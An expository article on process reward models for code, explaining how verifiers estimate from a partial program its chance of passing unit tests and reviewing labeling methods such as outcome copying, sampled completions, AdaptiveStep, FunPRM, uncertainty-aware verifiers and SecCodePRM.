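# Process reward models for code: estimating from a partial program whether it will pass its tests

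## What it means to score an unfinished program

A process reward model for code estimates, from an unfinished program, how likely the finished program is to work. A separate large language model, which the literature calls a policy or a generator, writes the program. Once the program is finished, running it is a good way to find out whether it works. The process reward model is used before there is anything to run, when a person or a search procedure must decide whether to use more computing time on the attempt.

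A generator writes in tokens, which are short words, pieces of words or symbols. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary from the problem statement and everything written so far, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It repeats this until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The text at any point, including the problem statement, is a prefix, and one sampled continuation of it to the end is a completion. A prefix may not contain any code. In *Smaller Models, Smarter Rewards*, Groeneveld, Qin and colleagues (2025) told their generator to discuss the problem, state the core idea in at most three sentences and elaborate on it before writing a script. Early in such an attempt, the "unfinished program" is a plan in English.

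A unit test runs a program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every test. Testing is automatic and takes little compute, but the result comes only after the program is finished. Half a function usually doesn't run, and the resulting syntax error doesn't show whether the approach was any good. An attempt of several hundred tokens therefore yields a single pass or fail, with no indication of which part of the program led to that result.

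A program can also pass its tests without being correct. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that almost all measured pass rates on HumanEval fell under a stricter set of tests, by up to 23.1% for single attempts. HumanEval is a widely used set of programming problems with a handful of hand-written tests each. APPS, the problem collection that Groeneveld and colleagues used, has the same weakness, since some of its problems come with very few tests. A model that learns to predict test results therefore learns to predict a pass for incorrect programs that the tests don't catch.

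### The success probability of a prefix

Write J for the verdict of the tests: J is 1 if a finished program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The success probability of a prefix is then

v(prefix) = E[J(completion)],

where E stands for the average over all the completions that the generator might produce from that point, each weighted by its probability. In concrete terms, stop the generator at the prefix, let it finish from there a thousand times, and run the tests on each result. If 300 programs pass, v is about 0.3.

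The letter v comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state on. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models* why this equals the probability of success. If every intermediate step earns nothing, the end earns 1 or 0, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, then the total reward of a completion is its final 1 or 0. The average of that reward over possible completions is the probability that it is 1.

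The value v depends on both the partial program and the generator that will finish it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines it as the probability that a particular language model will reach a correct answer from the partial text. A strong generator may correctly finish a half-written dynamic-programming solution nine times in ten, while a weak one fails nearly every time, so the same text has a high v for the first generator and a low v for the second.

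Sampling settings matter too. The most important is temperature. At a low temperature the model almost always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which changing only the temperature moved a diffusion model's single-attempt pass rate on HumanEval between 45.7% and 4.3%. Diffusion models do not write strictly from left to right, so the size of that drop may not carry over to ordinary generators. Temperature affects left-to-right models as well. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, found that for one such model a temperature of 0.2 worked best with one attempt per problem and 0.8 worked best with a hundred.

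A verifier, meaning any model that scores a program without running it, therefore learns the odds of success for the generator and settings that produced its training data. Further training of the generator changes those odds, so the verifier's target changes too. Groeneveld and colleagues list as a limitation that they had to assume the distribution of predicted correctness stays the same when the generator is trained further.

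### An example with two plans

Suppose the task is to decide whether any two numbers in an unsorted list add up to a given target. A common technique, called two pointers, starts with a marker at each end of the list. It moves the left marker inward when the sum is too small and the right marker inward when the sum is too large. This works only on a sorted list. Suppose also that half the time, the generator opens with a plan to sort the list and then use two pointers, and 80% of those completions pass. The other half of the time, it opens with a plan to use two pointers without sorting, and 20% of those completions pass.

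Neither number is 0 or 1, and for good reason. The sound plan can still end in a bad loop bound. The unsound one sometimes comes right because the generator, once it gets to the code, puts in a call to the sorting function that its plan never mentioned. Before either plan exists, the success probability is

v(prompt) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The same arithmetic holds at every prefix. Each completion has to pass through exactly one next token, so one can sort the completions into groups by that token. The overall success rate is the average of the groups' success rates, weighted by how often each group occurs:

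v(prefix) = sum over next tokens t of p(t | prefix) × v(prefix + t).

Lee and colleagues draw a tree of this kind from three sampled solutions to a mathematics problem, one of them correct. The opening words that all three share get the value 1/3. At the first fork, one solution splits from the other two. It is wrong, so its value from there on is 0. The other two share the value 1/2 until they split, after which the wrong one has the value 0 and the correct one has the value 1. The value before the first fork is the average of the values just after it, weighted by the share of solutions in each branch: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

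A verifier that sees only the prompt is exactly right to answer 0.5, even though neither plan has a 50% chance of passing. If both plans happen to open with the same sentence, 0.5 remains the right answer to the end of that sentence. The value depends on both how often the generator chooses each plan and how likely it is to succeed with each. If it chose the sorting plan nine times in ten, with everything else unchanged, the prompt's value would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

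### Pass@k, best-of-N, AUC and calibration

Four measures come up constantly in this literature. Two concern the programs that come out at the end, and two concern the scores.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy figure, so the usual practice, which *PythonSaga* (2024) sets out, is to draw a larger number n, count the c that pass, and compute for each problem

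1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k contains only failures. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. Pass@1 is simply the success probability of the bare problem statement, averaged over problems. Since the best temperature differs with k, authors often change it between measurements: *MultiPL-E* (2022) uses 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@10, so its two figures describe the same model under different odds.

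In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N programs, a verifier scores them, and only the top-scoring one is kept. If three of ten programs pass, a random pick succeeds 30% of the time and a perfect verifier succeeds every time. Pass@N is therefore the upper limit for best-of-N, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* describes it as the result of a choice by an oracle that knows the tests. Pass@1 is the success rate of a random pick, and selecting by a poor score can do worse. In that paper, choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token beat a random pick, while choosing by the summed log-probability could do slightly worse than random.

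AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Suppose two passing programs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failing ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. For unfinished programs, the highest possible AUC is usually below 1 because the outcome depends partly on code that hasn't been written yet. In the two-plan example, a verifier that gives the true probabilities, 0.8 after the sorting plan and 0.2 after the other, reaches an AUC of only 0.80. No verifier could do better at that point, because a fifth of the good plan's completions fail and a fifth of the bad plan's completions pass.

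A verifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the prefixes it scores at 0.7 lead to programs that pass. Calibration is independent of ranking. *Know What You Don't Know* points out that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the ranking, but it can ruin the calibration. If you halve every score, best-of-N picks the same programs, but the scores no longer match the pass rates. Conversely, a verifier that gives 0.5 after both plans is perfectly calibrated, because half of those attempts pass, but its scores don't help choose between them. The paper finds that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, which doesn't harm the ranking of candidates but causes errors in any rule that relies on the score's actual value.

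### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

The name "process reward model" is used both for models that predict whether the final result will be correct and for models that judge whether the steps so far are correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was early to distinguish the two. Both of its models output a "correct" or "incorrect" token after each step of a written solution. The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) was trained with every step labeled by whether the final answer was correct. The process-supervised reward model (PRM) was trained on human annotators' labels of whether the steps so far were correct.

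The correctness of the steps so far and the program's chance of passing its tests can disagree in either direction. If a program's plan is to compare every pair of numbers in a list of 200,000, each sentence of the plan may be true and each line of code may do what it should, but the program will still fail a test with a tight time limit. The same problem occurs in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral steps are sound but do not advance the solution. In an early phase, solutions built by adding one approved step at a time often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. The labelling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects, go further and accept a step as good even if it heads in the wrong direction, provided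 the approach is logical.

Conversely, the plan without sorting contains an error, and a strict checker would reject everything from that point on. Its success probability is still 0.2, because one completion in five repairs the error. It is unclear how a checker should label the steps after an error. Uesato and colleagues labelled all of them incorrect. The *VersaPRM* rules let a good step correct an earlier mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines its labels only by the position of the first error, on the grounds that correctness may become ambiguous after it. A forecast avoids this problem, because how often the generator's completions pass the tests is well defined for any prefix, including one with errors.

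*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves "PRM" for models that evaluate the current step and uses "value model" for those that forecast the final outcome. Other work still uses "PRM" for both. Gadetsky and colleagues note that the literature sometimes defines PRMs as value functions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, divide existing PRMs into those that judge steps and those that estimate whether a prefix can still lead to a correct result. Their own model is of the second kind. A PRM can also combine the two. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains one on a reward that adds the correctness of the final answer to a score for the current step.

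For code, the forecast is the more natural target. Running the tests gives J automatically for any completion, but no similar check can show that a single line is correct, and many lines are neither right nor wrong until the rest of the program establishes their purpose.

### The early mathematics verifiers

The methods come from work on school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a generator on grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They trained a verifier on those labels and used it to choose one of 100 solutions to each new problem. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator without a verifier.

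They also compared a verifier that gave a single score after the last token with one that gave a score after every token, always with the final result as its target. They called the second a token-level value function. Its task is harder and noisier, and it learned more slowly at first, but it ended up ahead and was still improving when the single-score verifier had begun to overfit. They guessed that scoring every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning throughout, while the single-score verifier could rely on memorised answers. With dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, the single-score verifier reached a similar level. Scoring every token thus entered the field largely as a way to get a better final score. The forecasts on partial solutions were a by-product, which they valued mainly because colouring the text by score showed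 where the verifier's confidence changed.

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on the same school problems and found little difference in final answers. When the verifier chose among 96 solutions, 14.8% of answers were wrong with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. A plausible reason is that in a short chain of arithmetic, a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer and correct steps to a right one, so checking the steps is almost the same as predicting the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to the dataset. Programs leave more room to fix a mistake later or to fail after a sound start.

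Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and collected far more labels, about 800,000 on the steps of 75,000 solutions. About 73% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14% of the solutions ended in the right answer. The selection exaggerates this gap, because they chose to show annotators convincing solutions with wrong answers. The PRM scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, and picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions for each problem solved 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question to choose from, the PRM reached 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

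This result did much to make step labels popular, but it is easy to read too much into it. The experiment compared how well the two models chose among finished solutions. The ORM had trained on every token, as in Cobbe and colleagues' design, but Lightman and colleagues used only its score at the last one. They did not test which model gives the better forecast halfway through a solution.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, took up that question with a short argument. Suppose ten sampled solutions share a prefix and six of them end correctly. Training copies the final label back onto the prefix, so the model meets the same text ten times, six times with the label 1 and four times with the label 0. It must give one score f to all ten, and the squared error is

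6 × (f − 1)² + 4 × f².

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives f = 0.6, the share of successes. No label for the prefix was 0.6, but the best single score for contradictory labels is their average, which estimates the probability of success. An "outcome" model that scores partial text is therefore predicting how the finished text will turn out. One study used such a model to steer generation, keeping the most promising partial solutions at each step. This solved 78.7% of instances of the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, compared with 11% for the generator's single most likely attempt.

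The argument holds for a model that fits its data perfectly and sees each prefix many times. Real prefixes rarely recur beyond the first few words, so in practice the model has to average across similar prefixes, and its estimates are only as good as its measure of similarity. Lee and colleagues measured the resulting error on school mathematics, using 256 sampled solutions per problem to approximate the true values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a verifier trained on copied labels had a root mean squared error of 0.28 with one generator and 0.25 with another. Training on explicit success rates for each token reduced the errors to 0.26 and 0.24. Both methods therefore capture some real information about partial solutions, but an error of a quarter of the scale is large when choosing between a plan with a value of 0.8 and one with a value of 0.2.

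Groeneveld and colleagues later applied the forecasting approach to Python problems, using test results in place of final answers and a small output layer, or value head, that gives a probability at each token. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also lists CodePRM, which derives its labels for intermediate steps from tree search and from running the code, without human annotators.

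## How unfinished programs get their labels

The success probability of a prefix is an average over every completion the generator might write, and Yu and colleagues point out that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so a verifier has to learn from labels that take less compute to produce. Most of the field uses one of two methods. The first labels every prefix of a finished program with that program's test result. The second samples some completions of a prefix and counts how many pass.

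### Copying the verdict backwards

Outcome copying labels every token of a program with the program's test result, 1 or 0, including the tokens of any plan written before the code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as the original way to train an outcome reward model.

Copied labels are right only on average, so a single one gives very little information about its prefix. If the unsound two-pointer plan happens to end in a passing program, every word of that plan gets a 1. The sentence "first sort the list" gets a 0 when the sorting program fails because of a loop bound.

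Outcome copying takes little compute, because one finished program and one test run label several hundred prefixes. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) notes that it uses data more efficiently than sampling completions, but its estimates are less accurate. Estimates from sampled completions improve as the number of completions grows.

### Sampling completions from a prefix

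The second method samples K completions of a prefix from the generator and runs the tests on each resulting program. If k of the K programs pass, the label is k/K. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this soft estimation. It also describes hard estimation, which labels the prefix 1 if at least one completion passes and 0 otherwise.

Each completion is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "pass" with probability p. The variance of one toss is p(1 − p), and averaging K independent tosses divides it by K, so the typical error of a soft label is

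sqrt(p(1 − p) / K).

A copied label is the case K = 1.

| Completions K | Error of the fraction at p = 0.5 | Error of the fraction at p = 0.2 | Chance that at least one passes at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 36 | 0.08 | 0.07 | more than 0.99 |

Halving the error requires four times as many completions. The sorting plan has a true value of 0.8, but with six completions, about one time in ten no more than three will pass, giving an estimate of 0.5 or lower.

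The last column shows a different problem, this one with hard labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the chance of a positive hard label as 1 − (1 − p)^N for N completions. This is pass@N measured from the prefix, and it can be far from p. With eight completions, the unsound plan (p = 0.2) gets a positive label about 83% of the time and the sorting plan (p = 0.8) almost always, so a verifier that learned these labels perfectly would score them at 0.83 and 1.00. Sampling more completions brings the scores closer together. The same paper therefore treats positive labels that rest on only a few successes as the least reliable.

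Hard labels make more sense if the aim is to judge whether the steps so far are correct. A single successful completion suggests that nothing in the prefix rules out a right answer. That inference is unreliable for code, because the completion may have repaired an error in the prefix.

The labels also depend on which model writes the completions. *SCAN* (2025) attributes wrong sampled labels mainly to that model's limitations, since a correct step gets a 0 if the model is too weak to finish the program. When the label is used as a forecast, this 0 is an error only if a different model writes the programs that the verifier later scores, because the label then reflects the wrong model's chance of success.

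The main obstacle to sampling completions is the amount of computation. For a 300-token program, sampling one completion from each token means generating an average of 150 more tokens 300 times, or about 45,000 tokens. Six completions from each token come to 270,000 tokens and 1,800 test runs, while outcome copying needs 300 tokens and one test run. Lee and colleagues describe the difference as quadratic growth with solution length for sampling and linear growth for outcome copying. Sampling at every token of every program is impractical, so anyone who uses this method has to choose which prefixes to sample from.

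### One main attempt with six branching points

Groeneveld and colleagues used the generator's uncertainty to choose where to branch. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, first wrote one main attempt at an APPS problem. The researchers then looked at the probability the model had assigned to each token it generated. Most were close to 1, and they branched at the six tokens with the lowest probabilities. The model wrote six new completions from each branching point, and the researchers ran all 36 programs on the problem's tests.

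Branches start at low-probability tokens because a branch at a near-certain token would begin by repeating the old text. A low probability can mean that several tokens were plausible, or that sampling happened to pick an unlikely token over a likelier one. In both cases, a new completion will probably differ from the old one, though the difference may be trivial, such as a choice between two synonyms.

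This design yields a pass fraction for each branching point, which Groeneveld and colleagues plotted as an approximate ground truth to compare with the verifier's predictions. Each plotted fraction is based on six completions and so has an error of up to 0.20. The error of 0.08 for 36 completions would apply only if all 36 started from the same place. They trained the verifier on each program's own pass or fail result instead of these fractions, as in plain outcome copying. Branching changes which programs carry the labels. Programs that share a long opening and then diverge give the verifier the same text with contradictory labels, which independent attempts seldom do after the first few words.

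The verdicts on a shared opening are not independent samples from it, however. Suppose the main attempt chose the sorting plan, and only the first branching point comes before that choice. Six completions start afresh and pass half the time. The other thirty keep the sorting plan and pass 80% of the time. The average label on the opening is then

(6 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.8) / 36 = 0.75,

although its true value is 0.5. If main attempts are ordinary samples, this evens out over many problems, because just as many of them begin with the unsound plan and pull the average down to 0.25. If only passing attempts can serve as the main attempt, it does not even out. Four in five passing attempts use the sorting plan, so the average settles at 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

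Groeneveld and colleagues say their method needs a correct solution to branch from, so they excluded the problems on which Phi-4-mini never produced a passing program. The verifier was therefore not trained on any problems where every attempt fails, which are the ones where stopping early would save the most computing time. Its scores on such problems are extrapolations and are likely to be too high.

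Even this more efficient design takes a lot of compute. One pass with 36 programs per problem took over 48 hours on a machine with four A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Groeneveld and colleagues therefore left the tuning of the branching rule to later work. Preliminary experiments suggested that more branching helps, but they did not have enough compute to find out where the benefit levels off.

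### Pooling solutions that share an opening

Token-supervised value models, which Lee and colleagues developed for mathematics, get fractions as labels without any extra completions. They sample a batch of solutions to each problem from the start, 100 for school mathematics and 25 for competition problems. The label of a token is then

(correct solutions that begin with the text up to this token) / (all solutions that begin with it).

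With software for fast generation, sampling took 4.6 hours for the school problems and 5.7 hours for the harder ones, on eight A100s.

Pooling gives informative labels only while solutions still overlap. Once a solution diverges from all the others, its group has one member, and its label is the same 0 or 1 that outcome copying would have given. Programs that begin with a free-form plan diverge early.

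In principle, pooling also improves on copying less than it seems to. Yu and colleagues' argument implies that the best score for copied verdicts is their average, which is the pooled fraction. Given the same solutions and a squared-error loss, the two methods therefore have the same optimal scores, and pooling can help only by making individual training updates less erratic. This is consistent with the modest fall in error that Lee and colleagues measured.

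A process reward model trained with one label per step must mark a whole step as wrong even if only its last few tokens are. In code, a loop condition may be correct until the generator writes "<=" instead of "<", but a label for the line marks all of it as wrong. In the comparison on school mathematics, the token-level verifier wrongly rejected correct solutions less often than the step-level one, by 8 to 14 percentage points, and accepted wrong ones about equally often. Wrong rejections directly harm a search that discards low-scoring beginnings, because it can lose correct solutions.

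### AdaptiveStep: cutting where confidence drops

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, split programs into steps where the generator's confidence is low. Like Groeneveld and colleagues, they measure confidence by the probability of the token that the generator sampled. They sample 30 attempts per problem, remove duplicates, and set a threshold so that the least confident 2% of all tokens fall below it. Each of those tokens becomes a cut. They took the 2% from a remark in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* about the share of human thinking that is deliberate, which is no evidence that it suits language models. The generator then writes eight completions from each cut, and the cut gets a hard label of 1 if any of them passes all tests, or 0 if none does.

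The code experiments used 1,745 training problems and 175 test problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, with a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder model as the generator. Solutions in the training set averaged 14.4 lines, but the method needed only 5.69 steps per solution. At eight completions per step, that is about 46 completions per program, compared with 115 if every line were a step.

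Liu and colleagues also report that about 80% of the cuts fall in code comments, and that 91% of those comments plan the lines that follow instead of explaining the lines before. They conclude that the generator is less confident when planning than when writing code, noting that comments make up only 19% of the tokens. Their own appendix contradicts this figure, giving comments 20% of the lines but 74% of the tokens. If the appendix is right, comments' share of the cuts is roughly the same as their share of the tokens. The pattern is clearer within the code itself, where Boolean operators such as "and" and "or" make up 0.26% of the tokens but 3.2% of the low-confidence ones.

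The resulting verifier had two uses. The first was to choose among finished programs, rating each by its lowest score at any step. It chose better than an outcome model trained on the same data with only the final position labelled, and its advantage held up better as the number of candidates grew. The second was to guide generation. Whenever the generator's most likely next token fell below the confidence threshold, the verifier scored the leading candidates and picked the best. This raised the pass rate from 26.3% to 28.0% on the 175 LeetCode test problems, a gain of three problems, and from 19.2% to 19.9% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems.

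Another comparison in the same paper makes it harder to credit the code labels for the improvement. On the LeetCode problems, the generator's single most likely attempts solved 46. Choosing the best of 64 programs solved 60 (34.3%) with a verifier trained only on mathematics and 66 (37.7%) with one trained on a mixture of code and mathematics. A verifier trained only on code also reached 37.7%. Much of the gain was therefore possible with a verifier that had seen no labelled programs. The mathematics experiments also suggest that the exact scoring points matter little once a verifier is trained. With 64 candidates, scoring at five random positions gave 90.2% and scoring at the low-confidence tokens gave 90.5%, while a second verifier did slightly better with the random positions.

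### FunPRM: one function, one step

AdaptiveStep ignores the structure of a program. Other researchers have labelled units that a programmer would recognise. CodePRM labels the sentences of a plan. According to *RM -RF* (2026), one group labelled single lines for reinforcement learning by compiling mutated versions of the code. Lines are an awkward unit because a long program has hundreds of them and many do nothing of interest on their own. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) labels functions instead.

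Generators often put all their code into one block, so the method prompts them to write separate functions without nesting, with high-level functions first and helpers after them. Each function starts with a docstring, a short comment that explains its purpose and approach. In one example, the program must find the median of two sorted lists. The main function lays out a binary search, a second function fetches the values on either side of a proposed split, and a third checks whether the split is right. The verifier gives a score after each function and rates the program by the average.

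Each label starts out as the fraction of sampled completions that pass the tests. Three models wrote programs for the training problems, and one of them, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote all the completions. The initial labels therefore estimate how often Qwen3-Coder-30B would succeed from each point, even when the verifier later judges programs by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They also don't match the verifier's instructions, which are to judge whether the code is correct so far rather than how often it leads to success.

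Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the noise by using the reliable test results that only finished programs have. Their method adds an adjustable correction to each sampled label, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Training then alternates between two levels.

At the lower level, the verifier takes one ordinary training step on partial programs, using the labels as currently corrected:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss on partial programs,

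where η is the step size. At the upper level, the updated verifier scores finished programs, and the method compares those scores with the test results. It then adjusts the corrections so that the lower-level step would have left a smaller loss on the finished programs.

With a squared-error loss, raising the label of one partial program makes the training step push that program's score up a little more. Because all scores come from the same network, the push also moves the scores of finished programs. The correction rises if those scores move towards the programs' test results and falls if they move away. Suppose a main function has a sound plan but got a label of 1 out of 4 by bad luck. Its label will drift upwards if the finished programs that the network treats as similar mostly pass and the verifier underrates them.

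The exact calculation needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network. Zhang and colleagues approximate them by shifting the verifier's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the loss on finished programs. They then compare how strongly the corrections affect the loss on partial programs at each position.

This procedure favors labels that help the verifier judge finished programs, which is a reasonable goal for best-of-N, but it doesn't require a corrected label to approach the true success probability of its prefix. A main function that often leads to failure could get a high label if that improves the final scores. The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is about how well the verifier selects finished programs. One could check the labels directly by sampling many more completions from each of a few hundred prefixes and seeing whether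 the corrections moved the labels closer to the fraction of these completions that pass.

In FunPRM's main experiment, o4-mini wrote eight programs for each of 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems. The programs FunPRM chose solved 106 problems (80.9%), compared with 104 (79.4%) for those chosen by an outcome model and 101 (77.1%) for the base model alone. The two-problem lead over the outcome model is too small to show which selection method is better.

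The scores are even closer in the ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time. The score was 80.1% without the function-style prompt and 80.2% without the label correction. The results by difficulty show that both versions solved 105 problems, so the difference between them is only rounding, and removing either component lost one problem. The version without the prompt is in effect an outcome model of the same design as FunPRM, so it is the fairest test of whether scoring functions separately helps.

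It is also unclear which set-up produced these numbers. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports the same scores of 80.9% for the full system, 79.4% for the outcome model and 80.2% without label correction. But it describes a verifier with 3 billion parameters and four candidates per problem, while the later paper describes 7 billion parameters and eight candidates. Such changes would normally alter the outcome on at least a few problems.

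The tests with weaker generators are more persuasive because they cover more problems: 454 from LiveCodeBench and 340 from BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use many software libraries.

| Generator | LiveCodeBench: base / outcome model / FunPRM (%) | BigCodeBench: base / outcome model / FunPRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 33.1 / 35.4 / 36.3 | 46.3 / 46.8 / 47.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 / 28.4 / 29.7 | 41.8 / 40.6 / 43.8 |
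| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0 / 18.7 / 21.4 | 40.9 / 40.6 / 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.9 / 18.0 / 19.6 | 36.3 / 39.0 / 39.7 |

FunPRM scores higher than the outcome model in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.2 points, though the comparisons share test problems, so the results are not independent. Some of the lead may come from the prompt, which changes the programs as well as how the verifier divides them. Ruling that out would require the success rate of a random pick among the function-style programs, which is not in the tables.

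Scoring after each function also has a limit. Zhang and colleagues found that o4-mini solved some hard problems with a single function. Such a program gets its only score after the last line, so the process reward model works as an outcome model.

### Modelling the uncertainty left by few samples

FunPRM tries to correct noisy labels, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li et al.) leaves them unchanged and has the verifier estimate its own confidence. For each prefix, the data give the number of successes K among N = 16 completions. A standard verifier is trained to output one number close to K/N. Li et al.'s verifier outputs a mean μ, which is the predicted success probability, and a concentration κ, which represents the verifier's confidence in that prediction.

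Together the two numbers define a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. It has a simple reading. A Beta distribution with mean 0.5 and concentration 100 describes roughly the confidence of someone who has seen 50 successes and 50 failures. Its standard deviation is

σ = sqrt(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)),

which is about 0.05 in this case. With the same mean and a concentration of 2, every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and σ is 0.29.

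Training maximises the probability that this belief assigns to the observed count. Suppose the verifier predicts μ = 0.5 for a prefix. With a very high concentration, meaning near certainty about that value, a count of 8 out of 16 has a probability of 0.196 and a count of 2 has a probability of 0.002. With a concentration of 2, each of the 17 possible counts has a probability of 0.059. Over many prefixes, the model therefore learns to predict a high concentration only where its predictions tend to match the counts. An extra term in the loss penalises high concentration wherever μ and K/N disagree, and Li and colleagues block this term from changing μ.

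They motivate the method by arguing that standard training forces a model to fit a noisy fraction as if it were the truth. That overstates the difference. The standard cross-entropy loss on the fraction K/N, multiplied by N, is

−K log p − (N − K) log(1 − p),

where p is the verifier's score. Apart from a constant, this is already the negative log-probability of seeing K successes in N independent completions. So the usual loss handles the sampling noise correctly for a single number. What Li and colleagues add is the second number, which separates a prefix that the verifier knows to be a coin toss from one that it cannot judge. The bare statement of the two-plan problem is of the first kind for a verifier that knows the generator well: the answer is 0.5, and no further sampling will change it.

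The tests used problems that combine text with images, mostly in mathematics, and did not include code. When choosing among 16 solutions, the new verifier improved average accuracy over a standard one by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the underlying model. Part of this gain came from a selection rule that marks down solutions with many uncertain steps. Removing the extra loss term, which was tested on only one model, lowered accuracy by about 1 point. The two verifiers were about equally good at detecting individual wrong steps.

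Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty to decide how much to sample. Their procedure generates solutions in batches and stops when the top solution's pessimistic score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it writes new continuations from a doubtful point in a promising solution. It used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate. Replacing the learned uncertainty with sqrt(μ(1 − μ)), which depends on the score alone, lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks with both models they tried, so the learned uncertainty contains information that the score does not. Labels for code have the same form, so the method would apply directly wherever the counts were kept.

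### Security labels without completions

All of these labels depend on running finished programs. The verifier in *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) scores unfinished code for security flaws. The usual tests check what a program does and rarely whether an attacker could abuse it, so the verifier's labels come instead from human annotators and static analysers, tools such as CodeQL that look for dangerous patterns in code without running it.

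Much of the training data consists of pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A program splits both into blocks at blank lines, adjusts the blocks to follow the code's logic, and aligns the two versions. A block of the vulnerable function gets a 0 if it overlaps with code that the repair changed, and a 1 otherwise. Every block of the repaired function gets a 1. Callers of a flawed function also get a 0, on the assumption that the flaw spreads to them. If only the function as a whole has a label, every block gets that label, as in outcome copying.

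This requires no sampling, so there is no sampling error and the labels do not depend on any generator. A 0 means that this block contains a flaw, even if the generator would have gone on to fix it. In the terms used earlier, the label indicates whether the code is sound so far. Such labeling is feasible here because a security flaw often has an identifiable location, which a wrong choice of algorithm usually lacks.

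The labels have their own defects. Vulnerable blocks make up only 7% to 27% of the blocks in vulnerable examples, and less than 1% of all blocks in some collections, so Yu, Mangal and colleagues gave them extra weight in training. They also left out two widely used collections in which vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as secure ones, because a verifier could have scored well on them by measuring length.

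On complete programs, the verifier correctly classified 72% of the examples in SVEN, a small collection with human labels, compared with 60% for the best earlier method. On another collection, PreciseBugs, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, was a perfect 1.0 for unfinished code but only 0.59 for complete programs. Detection should not get harder once all the code is visible. The reference labels for the unfinished code came from the same labelling procedure as the training data, so the perfect score may mainly show that the verifier has learned that procedure's rules.

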